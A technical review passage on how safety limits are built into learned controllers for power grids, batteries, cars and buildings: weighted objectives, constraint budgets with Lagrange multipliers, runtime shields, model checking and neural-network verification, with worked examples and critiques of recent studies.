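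However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the safety goal, because the new controller also had a fairness penalty and could observe the threat scores, which the researchers had introduced for it. The first cities to use such a system would have mostly human drivers, and in that kind of traffic the conflict rate barely improved. Rerouting the self-driving cars to even out their numbers across the network made it worse than the earlier controller's at 40 per cent.

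Islam and Li's conflict rate also measures how often the controller relied on the built-in check, not how many collisions occurred. It covers vehicles on crossing or merging paths, while the conflicts in Al Rafi and colleagues' study are all between a car and the one ahead. A controller could reduce one kind and increase the other, and neither study reports both. Al Rafi and colleagues leave pedestrians to future work, and Islam and Li do not measure pedestrian safety or waiting time. A city that chose a controller based on these results would leave pedestrians out of its evaluation as well as the reward.

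## Constraints and runtime checks in grid control

The self-driving cars in Colorado Springs had two protections against crossing traffic, a penalty in the reward and a built-in check that blocked unsafe moves. Designers of grid controllers have similar options when safety competes with cost, carbon or switching goals. They can make safety one more objective and show operators the trade-off, or set a budget for violations and train the controller to stay within it. They can also put a runtime check between the controller and the grid, which every action must pass before it takes effect.

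### Safety as an objective

Treating safety as an objective lets operators see how much of it they could have and what they would have to give up for it. On the congested Dutch day that Groeneveld and colleagues studied, a 100 per cent limit on N-1 loading would have allowed both the one-switch plan and the five-switch plan, but operators would not have seen that the four extra switches increased the margin by up to 20 points.

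*A Multi-objective Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning for Smart Grids* (Fischer, Fischer and Kirschstein, 2025), a student project at the Technical University of Munich, measures the trade-off between a low electricity bill and small safety corrections in controlling a household battery. The controller decides when to charge and discharge the battery in a simulated home with solar panels and an electric car. If it proposes an unsafe command, such as one that would overcharge the battery, a check corrects it to the nearest safe command.

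The students trained several controllers on data from July 2016 and ran each for a full year. Three used the PPO algorithm with fixed weights. A fourth used CAPQL, which learns one policy that accepts any weights, so the owner can change them without retraining. For comparison, a conventional planner optimised the battery's schedule from forecasts. The figures for the learned controllers are averages over five training runs:

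| Controller | Yearly cost | Corrections per year |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | €662 | 0 |
| PPO, 20% cost and 80% safety | €629 | 318 |
| PPO, 50% cost and 50% safety | €625 | 1,730 |
| PPO, 80% cost and 20% safety | €628 | 5,011 |
| CAPQL, adjustable weights | €644 | 5 |

The costs of the three PPO versions differ by less than €5, which is less than the variation between training runs, but the number of corrections differs by a factor of 16. Putting more weight on cost therefore did not measurably reduce it and made the controller far more dependent on the runtime check, a result that testing only the 80/20 weighting would not have revealed.

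CAPQL needed very few corrections, partly because the software adjusted its weights during operation. After each correction, safety received half the weight for about ten steps. Its weight then fell back towards a minimum that rose by one percentage point with every correction. But adjustable weights do not guarantee a good result. PCN, another algorithm that lets the owner choose the trade-off after training, needed more than 7,400 corrections and saved almost nothing compared with the planner.

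Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that treating safety as an objective does not guarantee it, because the result depends on the chosen weights. They also warn against computing a Pareto front first and removing the unsafe policies afterwards. For example, if an unsafe policy scores (10, 10) on savings and low emissions, and two safe policies score (8, 3) and (3, 8), the unsafe policy dominates both. It is then alone on the front, and removing it leaves the operator with no options. Adding safety as a third objective would keep both safe policies on the front. Imposing the safety limit before computing the front would also keep them, and would rule out the unsafe policy whatever the weights.

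### Safety as a budget

A constrained Markov decision process removes the safety limit from the weighting. The designer gives each violation a cost, for example 1 for every overloaded line at every step, and sets a budget d for the total. Training then has to solve

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total safety cost, usually with a discount on later steps. The designer can state the tolerated amount in physical terms and does not have to guess how many euros an overload is worth.

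Most training methods cannot handle the limit directly, so they combine it with the reward in a single expression called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The policy tries to raise L, while the multiplier λ moves in the direction that lowers it. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on automated driving, gives the same expression with the signs reversed and places the solution at the saddle point, where neither side can improve. After each round of training, the software measures the safety cost and updates the multiplier:

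λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η is a learning rate. Suppose the budget is two overloads per episode and η is 0.1. If the policy averages five overloads, λ rises by 0.3 and each overload lowers the score more in the next round. If it averages one, λ falls by 0.1.

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) points out that with λ fixed, the problem is equivalent to ordinary training on a combined reward. The budget helps because λ is updated automatically during training, whereas in the line-loading example the penalty had to be retuned by hand whenever the added goal gained weight. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026), for example, adjusts the multiplier according to observed voltage violations.

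The designer still has to choose η, which can be difficult. The multiplier responds only to violations that have already happened. If η is too small, violations continue for a long time, and if it is too large, λ overshoots and the policy becomes overcautious. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) calls such methods brittle because they need extensive tuning of this rate. In its experiments, both conventional and safety-constrained agents committed frequent and large violations early in training.

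Even a perfectly trained policy meets the budget only on average. Suppose each episode is a week and the budget is one overload per episode. A controller with no overloads in 51 weeks and 50 in the 52nd meets the budget, because it averages 0.96 overloads a week. If those 50 overloads occur on one line in successive five-minute steps, the line spends more than four hours above its limit. Discounting weakens the constraint further, because an overload late in the week counts for less than an early one.

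*PowerZooJax* uses two kinds of constraint. Its tasks for local networks require the expected cost to stay within a budget. Its task for a transmission operator requires the probability of a reserve shortfall or a thermal overload to be zero at every step, so safe operation at other times cannot offset a violation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires its limit to hold at every time step.

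A budget of zero is equally strict, since nonnegative costs can average zero only if they are all zero. But J_c − d can then never be negative, so the training update can raise λ but never lower it. As a result, early violations keep affecting the policy long after it has improved.

### A safety cost in topology control

In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (March 2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues applied a constrained Markov decision process to topology control. Their safety cost combines the share of buses with voltage outside the permitted range and the share of overloaded lines. They argue that strict limits give a learning agent only a pass-or-fail signal, which leads to overly cautious policies. They therefore turn the limits into a graded cost and describe the result as a problem with two objectives. This makes their method closer to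 a weighted sum than the word "constrained" suggests.

A network called the safety critic learns to predict the future safety cost of each action. Every 200 steps during training, the team also uses a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to review stored actions that earned a low reward and propose alternatives. The simulator runs these alternatives, and the results are added to the training data. The language model is not used once the controller is in operation, but it lengthened training from about 5 hours to 35.

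The researchers compared the full method with four others on two grids in Grid2Op. SAC is a standard learning algorithm, and ACE adds action suggestions from a language model without explicit safety information. The physics-guided version learns from corrective actions that a simulation has tested. Overload and voltage figures give the percentage of steps with at least one violation:

| Method | 36 buses: steps survived | Overload / voltage | 118 buses: steps survived | Overload / voltage |
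|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 518 | 2.49 / 7.07 | 92 | 1.03 / 4.34 |
| Physics-guided | 514 | 0.45 / 3.99 | 69 | 0.94 / 4.98 |
| ACE | 619 | 1.38 / 2.46 | 190 | 0.85 / 6.79 |
| ACE with safety critic | 684 | 1.50 / 3.67 | 271 | 0.49 / 3.11 |
| Full method | 1,028 | 0.82 / 1.44 | 357 | 0.42 / 1.73 |

The full method survived longest on both grids, but on the larger one it lasted only 357 steps, about 30 hours of a possible week. The violation rates leave out everything after a collapse, so they make short-lived controllers look safer than they are. The figure of 1,028 steps on the smaller grid is puzzling, because the paper describes the test episodes there as 864 steps long.

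Comparing ACE with and without the safety critic comes closest to isolating the effect of the safety cost. On the larger grid, the critic improved survival and lowered both violation rates. On the smaller grid, it also improved survival but raised both violation rates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the critic sometimes penalises actions too heavily on the smaller grid, where fewer actions are available.

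The published settings raise a different possibility. The policy's safety penalty is

max(0, predicted safety cost − tolerated cost).

The critic's output lies between 0 and 1, and the tolerated cost is 1, so the penalty is always zero. If the code matches the paper, the critic could affect the policy only through the network layers they share. The experiment would then be weak evidence either for or against training with a safety budget.

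### What zero violation means

Agents usually break their limits while they learn, which is a much bigger problem on a real grid than in a simulator. Li and colleagues published two algorithms in October 2026 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, keep the expected safety cost of every policy they execute during learning, and of the final policy, within the limit. The designer chooses δ, which applies to the whole run. With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that any of these policies has an expected cost above the limit.

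The algorithms need a policy that is already strictly safe, meaning that its expected cost is below the limit. They estimate rewards optimistically, to encourage exploration, and costs pessimistically. If a new policy might cost too much, they mix it with the known one by a random draw at the start of each episode. Suppose the limit is 10, the known policy costs 4, and the new one might cost up to 16. The algorithm then runs the known policy with probability

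(16 − 10) / (16 − 4) = 0.5,

and the expected cost is at most 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 10. That counts as zero violation, although half of the episodes run a policy that may cost 16.

The first episode is the most extreme case, because the new policy then acts at random. If an episode has 100 steps and each can cost at most 1, a random policy might cost 100. The algorithm therefore runs the known policy with probability 90/96, or about 94 per cent. This keeps the expected cost within 10, but leaves a 6 per cent chance that the random policy controls the plant for the whole episode. No grid operator could accept that risk, so the method would need a further safeguard.

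Li and colleagues also cover limits on the cost at a single time step, but these still apply to the expected cost. The limit also cannot be zero, because the known policy's cost must be below it and costs are never negative. The guarantee therefore cannot cover a rule that load shedding must never happen.

The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, and dynamics that stay the same across episodes. In the basic version, the designer must know the safe policy's exact cost. An extension estimates this cost by running the safe policy first, and still guarantees zero violation. If no safe policy is known, the algorithm has to look for one, and total violation stays below a bound that does not grow with the number of later episodes.

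The bound on the gap between the final policy and the best safe one shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The bound also grows with the number of states raised to the power 1.5. A 59-line grid has 2⁵⁹ states, or more than 10¹⁷, even if each state records only which lines are in service. The result is purely theoretical, and in this form it could apply only to very small or heavily simplified grids.

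### A budget shared by several agents

*MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which several agents run one grid, offers the clearest comparison between an objective and a budget. Each agent controls the substations in one zone. Switching in one zone can overload a line in another, so all agents share the safety costs. One version of the task sets a budget of zero for load shedding and islanding (the grid splitting into disconnected parts). Another sets a threshold for the total number of overloaded lines and lines that disconnect because of a lasting overload.

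The researchers tested trained agents on two years of data for a 14-bus grid, in 28-day episodes. The table gives the average share of an episode that the grid survived. With an agent that did nothing, the average was 18 per cent.

| Training | Several agents | One agent for the whole grid |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 79% | 38% |
| Zero budget for load shedding and islanding | 19% | 4% |
| Threshold for overloads | 4% | 1% |

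With several agents, the grid ran for about 22 days without the overload budget but failed after little more than one day with it. The agents without the budget still took safety into account, because their reward is a weighted sum of survival, overloads and economic cost. Treating safety as an objective therefore worked far better here than the Lagrangian method.

Yet Marchesini and colleagues describe the constrained agents' compliance with the limits as promising. The benchmark's cost accounting may explain how a controller can stay within its cost limit and still black out the grid. An episode ends when the grid fails, and safety costs stop accumulating, so an early collapse keeps the total low. Load shedding and islanding both end the episode, so a failure in the first hour adds no more to the undiscounted cost than one in the fourth week.

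Designers could correct this by penalizing agents for all the time remaining after a collapse, as the L2RPN competition did for blackouts. The results come from Lagrangian versions of one learning algorithm on a small grid, so they do not rule out better ways to train with a budget. The benchmark does not yet include N-1 security explicitly. Marchesini and colleagues recommend testing agents offline, then alongside human operators without giving the agents control, and adding safety filters before wider use.

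### Checking each action

A runtime check does not depend on the controller's training, so it can block a dangerous action in a situation that the training did not cover. Operators can install it without knowing how the controller works.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, published by Gitesh Malik in April 2026, describes such a check for Grid2Op:

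1. The learned policy proposes to disconnect one line or to do nothing.
2. A simulator predicts the loading of every line one step ahead.
3. If no line exceeds the threshold, the action goes ahead.
4. If any line does, the check replaces the action.

The paper describes the replacement in two ways. In the main text, the check searches for a safe action that differs as little as possible from the proposed one. In the appendix, it replaces the proposed action with no action. The difference matters after an outage, because doing nothing leaves an overloaded line overloaded, while a search might find a switching action that relieves it.

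Malik compared an ordinary policy with a hierarchical one, in which a high-level policy chooses a goal for the grid's layout and a lower layer carries it out. Episodes lasted up to 200 steps, or just under 17 hours. The policies were trained only on the small grid.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Blocked actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal operation | Ordinary | 164 | 0.92 | – |
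| | Ordinary with check | 188 | 0.89 | – |
| Small grid, line outage | Ordinary | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Ordinary with check | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchical with check | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Ordinary | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Ordinary with check | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Hierarchical with check | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

Adding the check to the ordinary policy tripled survival after an outage. The hierarchical controller did better still, but it hardly used the check, so most of its advantage probably came from a better policy. Testing the hierarchical policy under outages without the check would have settled the question, but Malik did not do this.

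On the large grid, every controller survived to the end, so the test could not show whether the check prevents failures. The check lowered the hierarchical policy's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87, but the ordinary policy reached 0.88 on its own. These results do not support Malik's conclusion that ordinary learned policies are insufficient for safety-critical grid control.

The check did not reduce performance in normal operation. Total reward rose from 1,820 to 2,412, and reward per step from about 11.1 to 12.9. That reward penalises overloads, though, and the paper does not report money spent or energy lost. The design does give up some performance by letting the controller only disconnect lines, not redispatch generators or split substations, which are often better remedies. Malik acknowledges that a fixed set of actions may prevent the controller from finding the best one.

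### What a check can miss

The peak loading of 1.14 shows the most basic limit of a check, which can block actions that would cause an overload but cannot prevent an outage from causing one. Once a line is overloaded, there may be no single action that brings the grid back within its limits, and the outcome then depends on the fallback. The cooling plants could fall back on an ordinary controller, but in a grid, doing nothing may be the worst response to an overload.

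A short look-ahead can also let the controller enter a state where no safe action is available. Suppose disconnecting a line would leave the busiest remaining line at a loading of 0.97, and the check approves the action because its threshold is 0.98. Rising demand then adds 0.01 to the loading at each step, so the line reaches 1.01 after four steps. In Grid2Op, the controller may have to wait some time before it can reconnect a line. If no other switching action relieves the overload, every available action now fails the check. Simulating five steps ahead with a demand forecast would have revealed the overload. Malik names longer look-aheads as important future work, particularly for delayed overloads.

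The check also covers only the current state of the equipment. To protect N-1 security, it would have to simulate every listed outage for every action it considers, which on the 186-line competition grid adds up to 186 simulations per action. This may be practical for one proposed action, but it takes much more computation when the check has to search for a replacement.

The check does not protect quantities it leaves out. Its main measure is line loading, so it could allow an action that lowers loading but raises voltage, as the damping measures in Spain did. The tests also could not reveal errors in the check's model, because the same simulator both predicted and produced the outcomes. A real grid will differ from any model of it. Malik notes that real operation would require either a fast, reliable substitute for the simulator or cautious approximations.

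A check also cannot make a poor policy competent. In *Geometric Pareto Control*, Wu and Scaglione (2026) tested PPO with a one-step check on five simulated robots that had to reach their goals without colliding. The check raised the share of collision-free runs from 5 to 8 per cent with fixed obstacles, but the share stayed at zero when the obstacles moved. No run ended with all the robots arriving safely.

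### Priorities that follow the state of the grid

Operators' priorities change during the day. Cost matters most on a quiet grid, but much less when a line approaches its limit. Geometric Pareto Control, a method Wu and Scaglione introduced in May 2026, adjusts the weights on the objectives to the grid's measured state without retraining.

Before operation, conventional optimisation software solves the control problem for many grid conditions and sets of objective weights, always treating the physical limits as strict constraints. Neural networks then learn a continuous map of the solutions, in which neighbouring points correspond to similar actions. During operation, the controller finds the present grid state on this map, moves towards the solutions that suit the current priorities, and converts the point it reaches into an action.

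The priorities come from an urgency score for each objective:

φ = e^(kδ/ε) − 1,

where δ runs from 0 to 1 and, for a safety objective, measures how close the grid is to the limit. The constants k and ε set how sharply urgency rises. The controller adds a small constant to each score and divides by the total to get the weights. Suppose k/ε is 5, the small constant is 0.1, and thermal limits, voltage and cost all have δ = 0.1. Each then receives a third of the weight. If the thermal value rises to 0.9, its urgency goes from 0.65 to 89, and it receives about 98 per cent of the weight. The shift is smooth and begins before any violation, whereas the household battery's safety weight rose only after the check had intervened.

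Wu and Scaglione prove that the actions stay within the limits as long as the controller's error on the map is small compared with the margin in the stored solutions. For example, if the stored solutions keep every line at least 0.05 below its limit and a unit of error on the map changes loading by at most 0.5, the controller can tolerate an error of up to 0.1. The proof assumes that the physics is known and that the grid stays within the range of conditions used to build the map.

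In tests on a 30-bus grid whose line parameters differed from their nominal values by up to 3 per cent, all 300 of the method's decisions met the limits. Its total score was 0.25 per cent worse than that of a full optimisation, and each decision took 12.6 milliseconds. A conventional controller that solved an optimisation problem at every step came slightly closer to the best score, but it took 1.2 seconds per decision and broke a limit once.

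Two reinforcement learning methods, including one designed to handle constraints, met the limits in none of the 300 steps. The comparison is unfair because they trained on the nominal grid, while Geometric Pareto Control built its map using varied line parameters. As with the cooling trials, its perfect record over a short test does not rule out rare failures.

### Adding a goal and retraining

When safety is one of a controller's objectives, an operator who adds a carbon goal and retrains the controller has to choose the trade-off again, because the old weights were a compromise between the old goals. A new Pareto front would show how much security would be lost by lowering emissions, but security may still fall below its previous level unless someone requires the controller to maintain it.

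A budget stays in force, and λ rises during retraining if the carbon goal makes violations more attractive. But violations can still become more frequent within the budget. A controller that used to average 0.2 overloads a week under a budget of 1 may now average 1 without exceeding it. The protection also depends on successful training, which the results from *MARL2GRID-TR* show is not guaranteed.

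One of Li and colleagues' algorithms reduces the need for retraining. It first explores safely without using any weights, then computes a safe policy for any weights the operator assigns to the existing goals, without further trials. The proof of safety relies only on what the algorithm has learned about costs and dynamics, so the policy should also be safe for a new goal, although it may be far from optimal. Geometric Pareto Control also adapts to new priorities among its existing goals, but a new goal requires new solutions and a new map.

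A runtime check is the only one of these protections that needs no change when the controller's goal changes, because it tests actions and not the reasons for them. But a new goal can change how often the check has to correct the controller. In the household study, the same check made 318 corrections a year when cost had a weight of 20 per cent and 5,011 when it had a weight of 80 per cent. If the check failed in one case out of a thousand, about five unsafe commands a year would get through instead of one every three years. As in the line-loading example, the new goal may also keep the grid closer to its limit for more of the time.

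None of these studies adds a goal to a grid controller and retrains it while leaving the runtime check unchanged. This experiment would be simple to run in Grid2Op. It would compare the old and new controllers on blocked actions, worst N-1 loading and violations in the worst single episode, using outages absent from both controllers' training. A sharp rise in blocked actions would warn operators before the grid exceeded any limit. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison after every retraining, along with any mathematical proof about the finished controller.

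## Verifying several requirements at once

Verifying a trade-off means showing that one controller, with one set of weights and settings, meets all its requirements together. If tests use different versions of the controller, an engineer might show that one version prevents overloads and another stays within the cost budget, without having any version that does both. Testing a single version against one limit at a time can also understate how often it fails. A controller that breaks each of ten limits in 1 per cent of weeks may break at least one of them in as many as 10 per cent of weeks.

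Two mathematical methods address this problem. Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability that a modelled system meets its requirements, and neural-network verification bounds how far a network can violate a limit.

### Four requirements for one car

In *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking*, Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) applied model checking to a simulated car driven on a highway by a learned agent. The agent trained without delays, so it drives badly when its data or calculations arrive late. With a fixed delay of 0.2 seconds, its probability of leaving the lane rose from 0.01 to 23 per cent.

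The researchers therefore added a switch that hands control to a simple rule-based controller when data are late. The designer chooses how long the switch waits (0.1 or 0.2 seconds) and which of two fallback controllers takes over, which gives four basic settings.

The team first describes the switch as a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks. They then replace each timing condition with a probability, which turns the diagram into a Markov decision process. At some points in this model the designer chooses a setting, and at others what happens next is random. Delays follow a roughly exponential distribution with an average of 0.2 seconds, so about 61 per cent exceed 0.1 seconds and 37 per cent exceed 0.2. The team estimates the other probabilities by running the simulator and counting how often each event occurs. The model contains only the frequencies of events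 while the neural network drives, not the network itself.

The four metrics, all better when lower, are:

- the expected controller cost, which is higher when a fallback controller drives
- the probability that the time to collision is 14.46 seconds or less
- the probability that the headway, the time gap to the car in front, is 3.97 seconds or less
- the probability of leaving the lane.

The two time values come from the agent driving alone with the same delays, when it fell to or below them 10 and 50 per cent of the time. The table gives the model checker's results for each setting, two sets of thresholds, and a compromise:

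| | Cost | Short time to collision | Short headway | Lane departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback 1 after 0.1 s | 1.849 | 6.8% | 31.6% | 16.4% |
| Fallback 1 after 0.2 s | 1.889 | 6.6% | 31.3% | 16.4% |
| Fallback 2 after 0.1 s | 1.933 | 3.1% | 18.6% | 17.5% |
| Fallback 2 after 0.2 s | 1.934 | 3.1% | 19.1% | 17.5% |
| Looser thresholds | 2.0 | 4.0% | 23% | 17.4% |
| Stricter thresholds | 1.9 | 3.5% | 22% | 16.9% |
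| Compromise | 1.900 | 4.0% | 21.9% | 17.2% |

### Thresholds that conflict

Each of the stricter thresholds is achievable on its own, but the model checker proved that no way of using the four settings meets them all. For example, a switch that picks one setting at random for each run would have to use fallback 2 in at least 88 per cent of runs to bring short times to collision down to 3.5 per cent, but could use it in at most 46 per cent to keep lane departures at 16.9 per cent. The proof also covers switches that change their setting during a run.

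No single setting meets the looser thresholds, but a mix of two does. Both settings with fallback 1 fail the collision and headway thresholds, and both with fallback 2 fail the lane threshold. Using fallback 2 in 80 per cent of runs and fallback 1 in the rest, both after 0.1 seconds, meets all four thresholds, with 3.8, 21.2 and 17.3 per cent on the three safety metrics and a cost of 1.92. However, these thresholds apply to averages, as the safety budgets in grid control do, and every individual run would still use a setting that fails at least one of them.

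*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008), an early treatment of this kind of question, reduced it to linear programming. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012) introduced a step-by-step method, and Su and colleagues' software, MOPMC, works in a similar way. Each step chooses weights for the metrics and finds the best strategy for those weights, which gives one achievable point and a boundary that no strategy can cross. Mixtures of the achievable points fill in the set of possible results from the inside, while the boundaries enclose it from the outside. If no point within the boundaries meets every threshold, no strategy can meet them all. Weighted sums do not miss any of the best trade-offs here, because strategies may be randomized.

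When the thresholds conflict, MOPMC can look for a compromise. The designer may impose hard limits on some averages and define a penalty for missing the other targets. For the stricter thresholds, Su and colleagues minimised the average squared distance from the four targets. The compromise meets the cost and headway targets but misses the other two. (The paper's text gives 3.77 per cent for short times to collision, but its results table implies 4.00, which agrees with the simulation.)

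This penalty brings back the problem of units. A miss of 0.005 counts equally on every metric, although it is 14 per cent of the collision target and only 0.3 per cent of the cost target. The penalty also penalises results that are safer than their targets. A designer who cared mainly about collisions would need to weight the distances differently or make the collision target a hard limit.

The chosen thresholds also hide the fact that the switch increases lane departures. With the same delays, the vehicle left the lane 11.5 per cent of the time under the agent alone, and at least 16.4 per cent of the time with the switch, whatever the strategy. The fallback controllers base their decisions only on headway and time to collision, and they improve both but make lane keeping worse. If the designer had required that lane departures not increase, the model checker would have found no strategy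 that qualified.

The model's predictions closely match separate simulations of the compromise at the delay used to build the model. This shows that the model reproduces the simulator, which also supplied many of the model's probabilities. When Su and colleagues changed the probabilities by up to 15 per cent, the median results stayed close to the originals, but the spread grew. A safety limit depends more on the worst case than on the median, and they leave calculating worst-case bounds to future work.

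### From a car to a grid or cooling plant

The same analysis could apply to a switch between a learned grid controller and a conventional one, but most of the model would have to change. A delay of 0.2 seconds matters when a controller is damping oscillations, but not when it acts every five minutes. For slower controllers, the switch would have to respond to missing measurements, a failed calculation or an unfamiliar grid state. A grid would also need a fallback controller that can actively relieve an overload.

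The metrics might be the probability of losing N-1 security, the probability that voltage comes close to a relay's trip setting, the energy not delivered, cost and emissions. For cooling, they might include the minutes left before servers overheat after a chiller failure.

The probabilities would be the hardest part to supply. In the model, what happens next depends only on the present state, so the state would have to include anything that makes failures cluster, such as a storm or a congested communication network. Serious outages are also rare, and a simulation that contains none does not show that their probability is zero. Model checking therefore cannot prove that an event never happens if the model's probabilities come only from counting how often events occurred.

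Model size is another obstacle. The car model has about 19,000 states for 20 time steps and 1.9 million for 200, so ten times as many steps produce about a hundred times as many states. At that rate, a week of five-minute steps would need nearly 200 million states, even with the traffic reduced to a few yes-or-no facts. A model that recorded the state of every line would be far larger. For the 200-step car model, MOPMC took 16 seconds on a graphics processor to decide whether a set of thresholds was achievable.

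### Bounding a neural network's worst output

Researchers can also analyse the neural network itself. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, bounded the prediction errors of networks for grids with 14 to 200 buses. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, extended worst-case analysis to operating limits on grids with up to 793 buses. Their networks take the demand at every load and predict the voltages at the cheapest operating point within the limits. Fixed formulas then convert the voltages into line currents and generator output.

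The verifier, α,β-CROWN, works with whole ranges of inputs instead of single cases. A typical neuron outputs max(0, z), which is zero when its input z is negative and equal to z otherwise. If z can be positive or negative within the range, the verifier encloses this bent function between two straight lines. It combines the lines from layer to layer to get a linear bound on the final output, and the highest value of that bound is easy to calculate.

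For example, suppose a network's settings lead to a line loading of

0.4 + x − max(0, 2x − 1),

where x is demand, scaled from 0 to 1. The last term could represent a local generator that starts when demand passes one half. The highest loading is 0.9, at x = 0.5. The simplest straight line below max(0, 2x − 1) is zero, which gives a bound of 0.4 + x. At full demand that is 1.4, so the verifier cannot yet confirm the limit of 1.0.

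The verifier can then split the range at x = 0.5. Below that point, the last term is exactly zero, so the loading is 0.4 + x, which is at most 0.9. Above it, the term is exactly 2x − 1, so the loading is 1.4 − x, which is also at most 0.9. The limit therefore holds for every demand in the range. The verifier could also have avoided the split by changing the lower line to x − 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.9.

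Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that a requirement combining several conditions passes only when the verifier has certified each one. Checking the conditions separately is safe here because every certificate covers the same network and the same full range of inputs.

To find a ceiling on the worst violation, Giraud and colleagues test a trial value and raise or lower it according to the answer. A calculation that runs out of time counts as a failure to certify, so the final ceiling is valid but may be much too high. They also trained some networks with a penalty on a quickly calculated version of this ceiling. The table shows how far voltage could go beyond its limits, in per unit. The test results and the first ceiling are for the networks trained with the penalty:

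| Grid | Neurons in each of three hidden layers | Largest violation in 5,000 tests | Proved ceiling | Ceiling without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 100 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 3.44 |
| 118 buses | 100 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.32 |
| 300 buses | 150 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 2.73 |
| 793 buses | 250 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 53.0 |

The penalty makes the bounds far more useful, but they are not yet good enough for operation. On the largest grid, the true worst violation is between 0.05 and 0.35 per unit, and even the lower figure could be serious. Giraud and colleagues describe all operating limits as verified, meaning that they calculated an upper bound on the violation of each type of limit. Among these voltage-predicting networks, that bound was zero only for the line limits on the 57-bus grid.

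Adding the safety goal also worsened the match between predicted and actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, the average match at individual loads fell from 89.5 to 84.9 per cent for active power and from 81.7 to 72.0 per cent for reactive power. The bounds apply to the predicted voltages, but a real grid would have to serve the actual demand, so its voltages could differ. A second type of network predicts only generator settings and leaves the rest to a conventional power-flow calculation, which matches demand exactly. But the verifier cannot bound the result of that calculation, so it can check only the generators' limits.

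The bounds also hold only for demand between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out that a neural network still produces an output when the requested state is physically impossible, whereas a conventional solver can report that it found no solution. A controller that relies on such a proof therefore needs a separate check that its inputs are within the proved range.

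Software errors in verifiers are another reason for caution. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the verifier α,β-CROWN won and solved 3,164 cases in the regular track, with one incorrect result or missing counterexample. The organisers eventually want verifiers to supply proofs that other software could check. The competition's power-flow benchmark, in a separate track, has networks with up to 680,000 parameters. It covers power balance, line flows, generator output and voltage, but only for small changes around one pattern of demand.

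### From one action to a sequence

The bounds from Giraud and colleagues cover a single operating point. They do not show whether a generator can move from one predicted setting to the next in time, and the researchers leave such ramping limits to future work.

A verifier can check a sequence of steps by including a model of how the grid responds. It calculates a set containing every state the grid could reach after one step, then uses that set as the starting point for the next. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) contrasts this with analysing all the steps in one calculation and describes a trade-off between the amount of computation and the tightness of the bounds. Each set is slightly too large, and the excess can build up. If the excess widens the range of possible states by 5 per cent at every five-minute step, the range grows by 80 per cent in an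 hour and more than a millionfold in a day.

Another approach is to prove that the controller can never leave a safe set. If every room temperature between 18 and 25 °C leads to another in that range at the next step, the room stays in the range indefinitely. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses this idea for a learned heating and cooling controller. It bounds how quickly the controller's output and the building's temperature can change, then checks that they remain in the safe set together. The proof depends on the particular controller and on building behaviour estimated from data, so a broken fan or an open window could invalidate it.

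### Proof and testing

Testing can miss a dangerous condition that a proof would have to cover. Suppose a controller overloads a line in only one in 10,000 of the demand patterns that a test generates. A test of 500 random patterns has a 95 per cent chance of missing the fault, and a test of 5,000 has a 61 per cent chance. A verifier cannot correctly certify that the line stays within its limit if the range of demand it checks includes any such pattern. But the worst-case bound it calculates does not show how often violations happen, so operators need tests as well.

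If every test episode has the same chance p of failure and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3 / n.

The damping study used 500 test episodes. Even if none of them failed, one could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.6 per cent per episode.

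A grid operator might require fewer than one failed week in ten years (520 weeks). Showing this with the same confidence takes 3 × 520 = 1,560 independent weeks without a failure, or 30 years of operation. If one week fails during the test, the number of weeks needed rises to about 2,470. The final test in the 2026 grid competition had 208 weeks, so even if the Amsterdam controller had completed all of them, the result would have shown only that fewer than about one week in 69 fails.

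The test should count a week as failed if the controller breaks any of its requirements. The 1,560 weeks then cover all the requirements together. If the operator instead tests five requirements separately, each at 95 per cent confidence, the confidence that all five conclusions are correct may be as low as 75 per cent.

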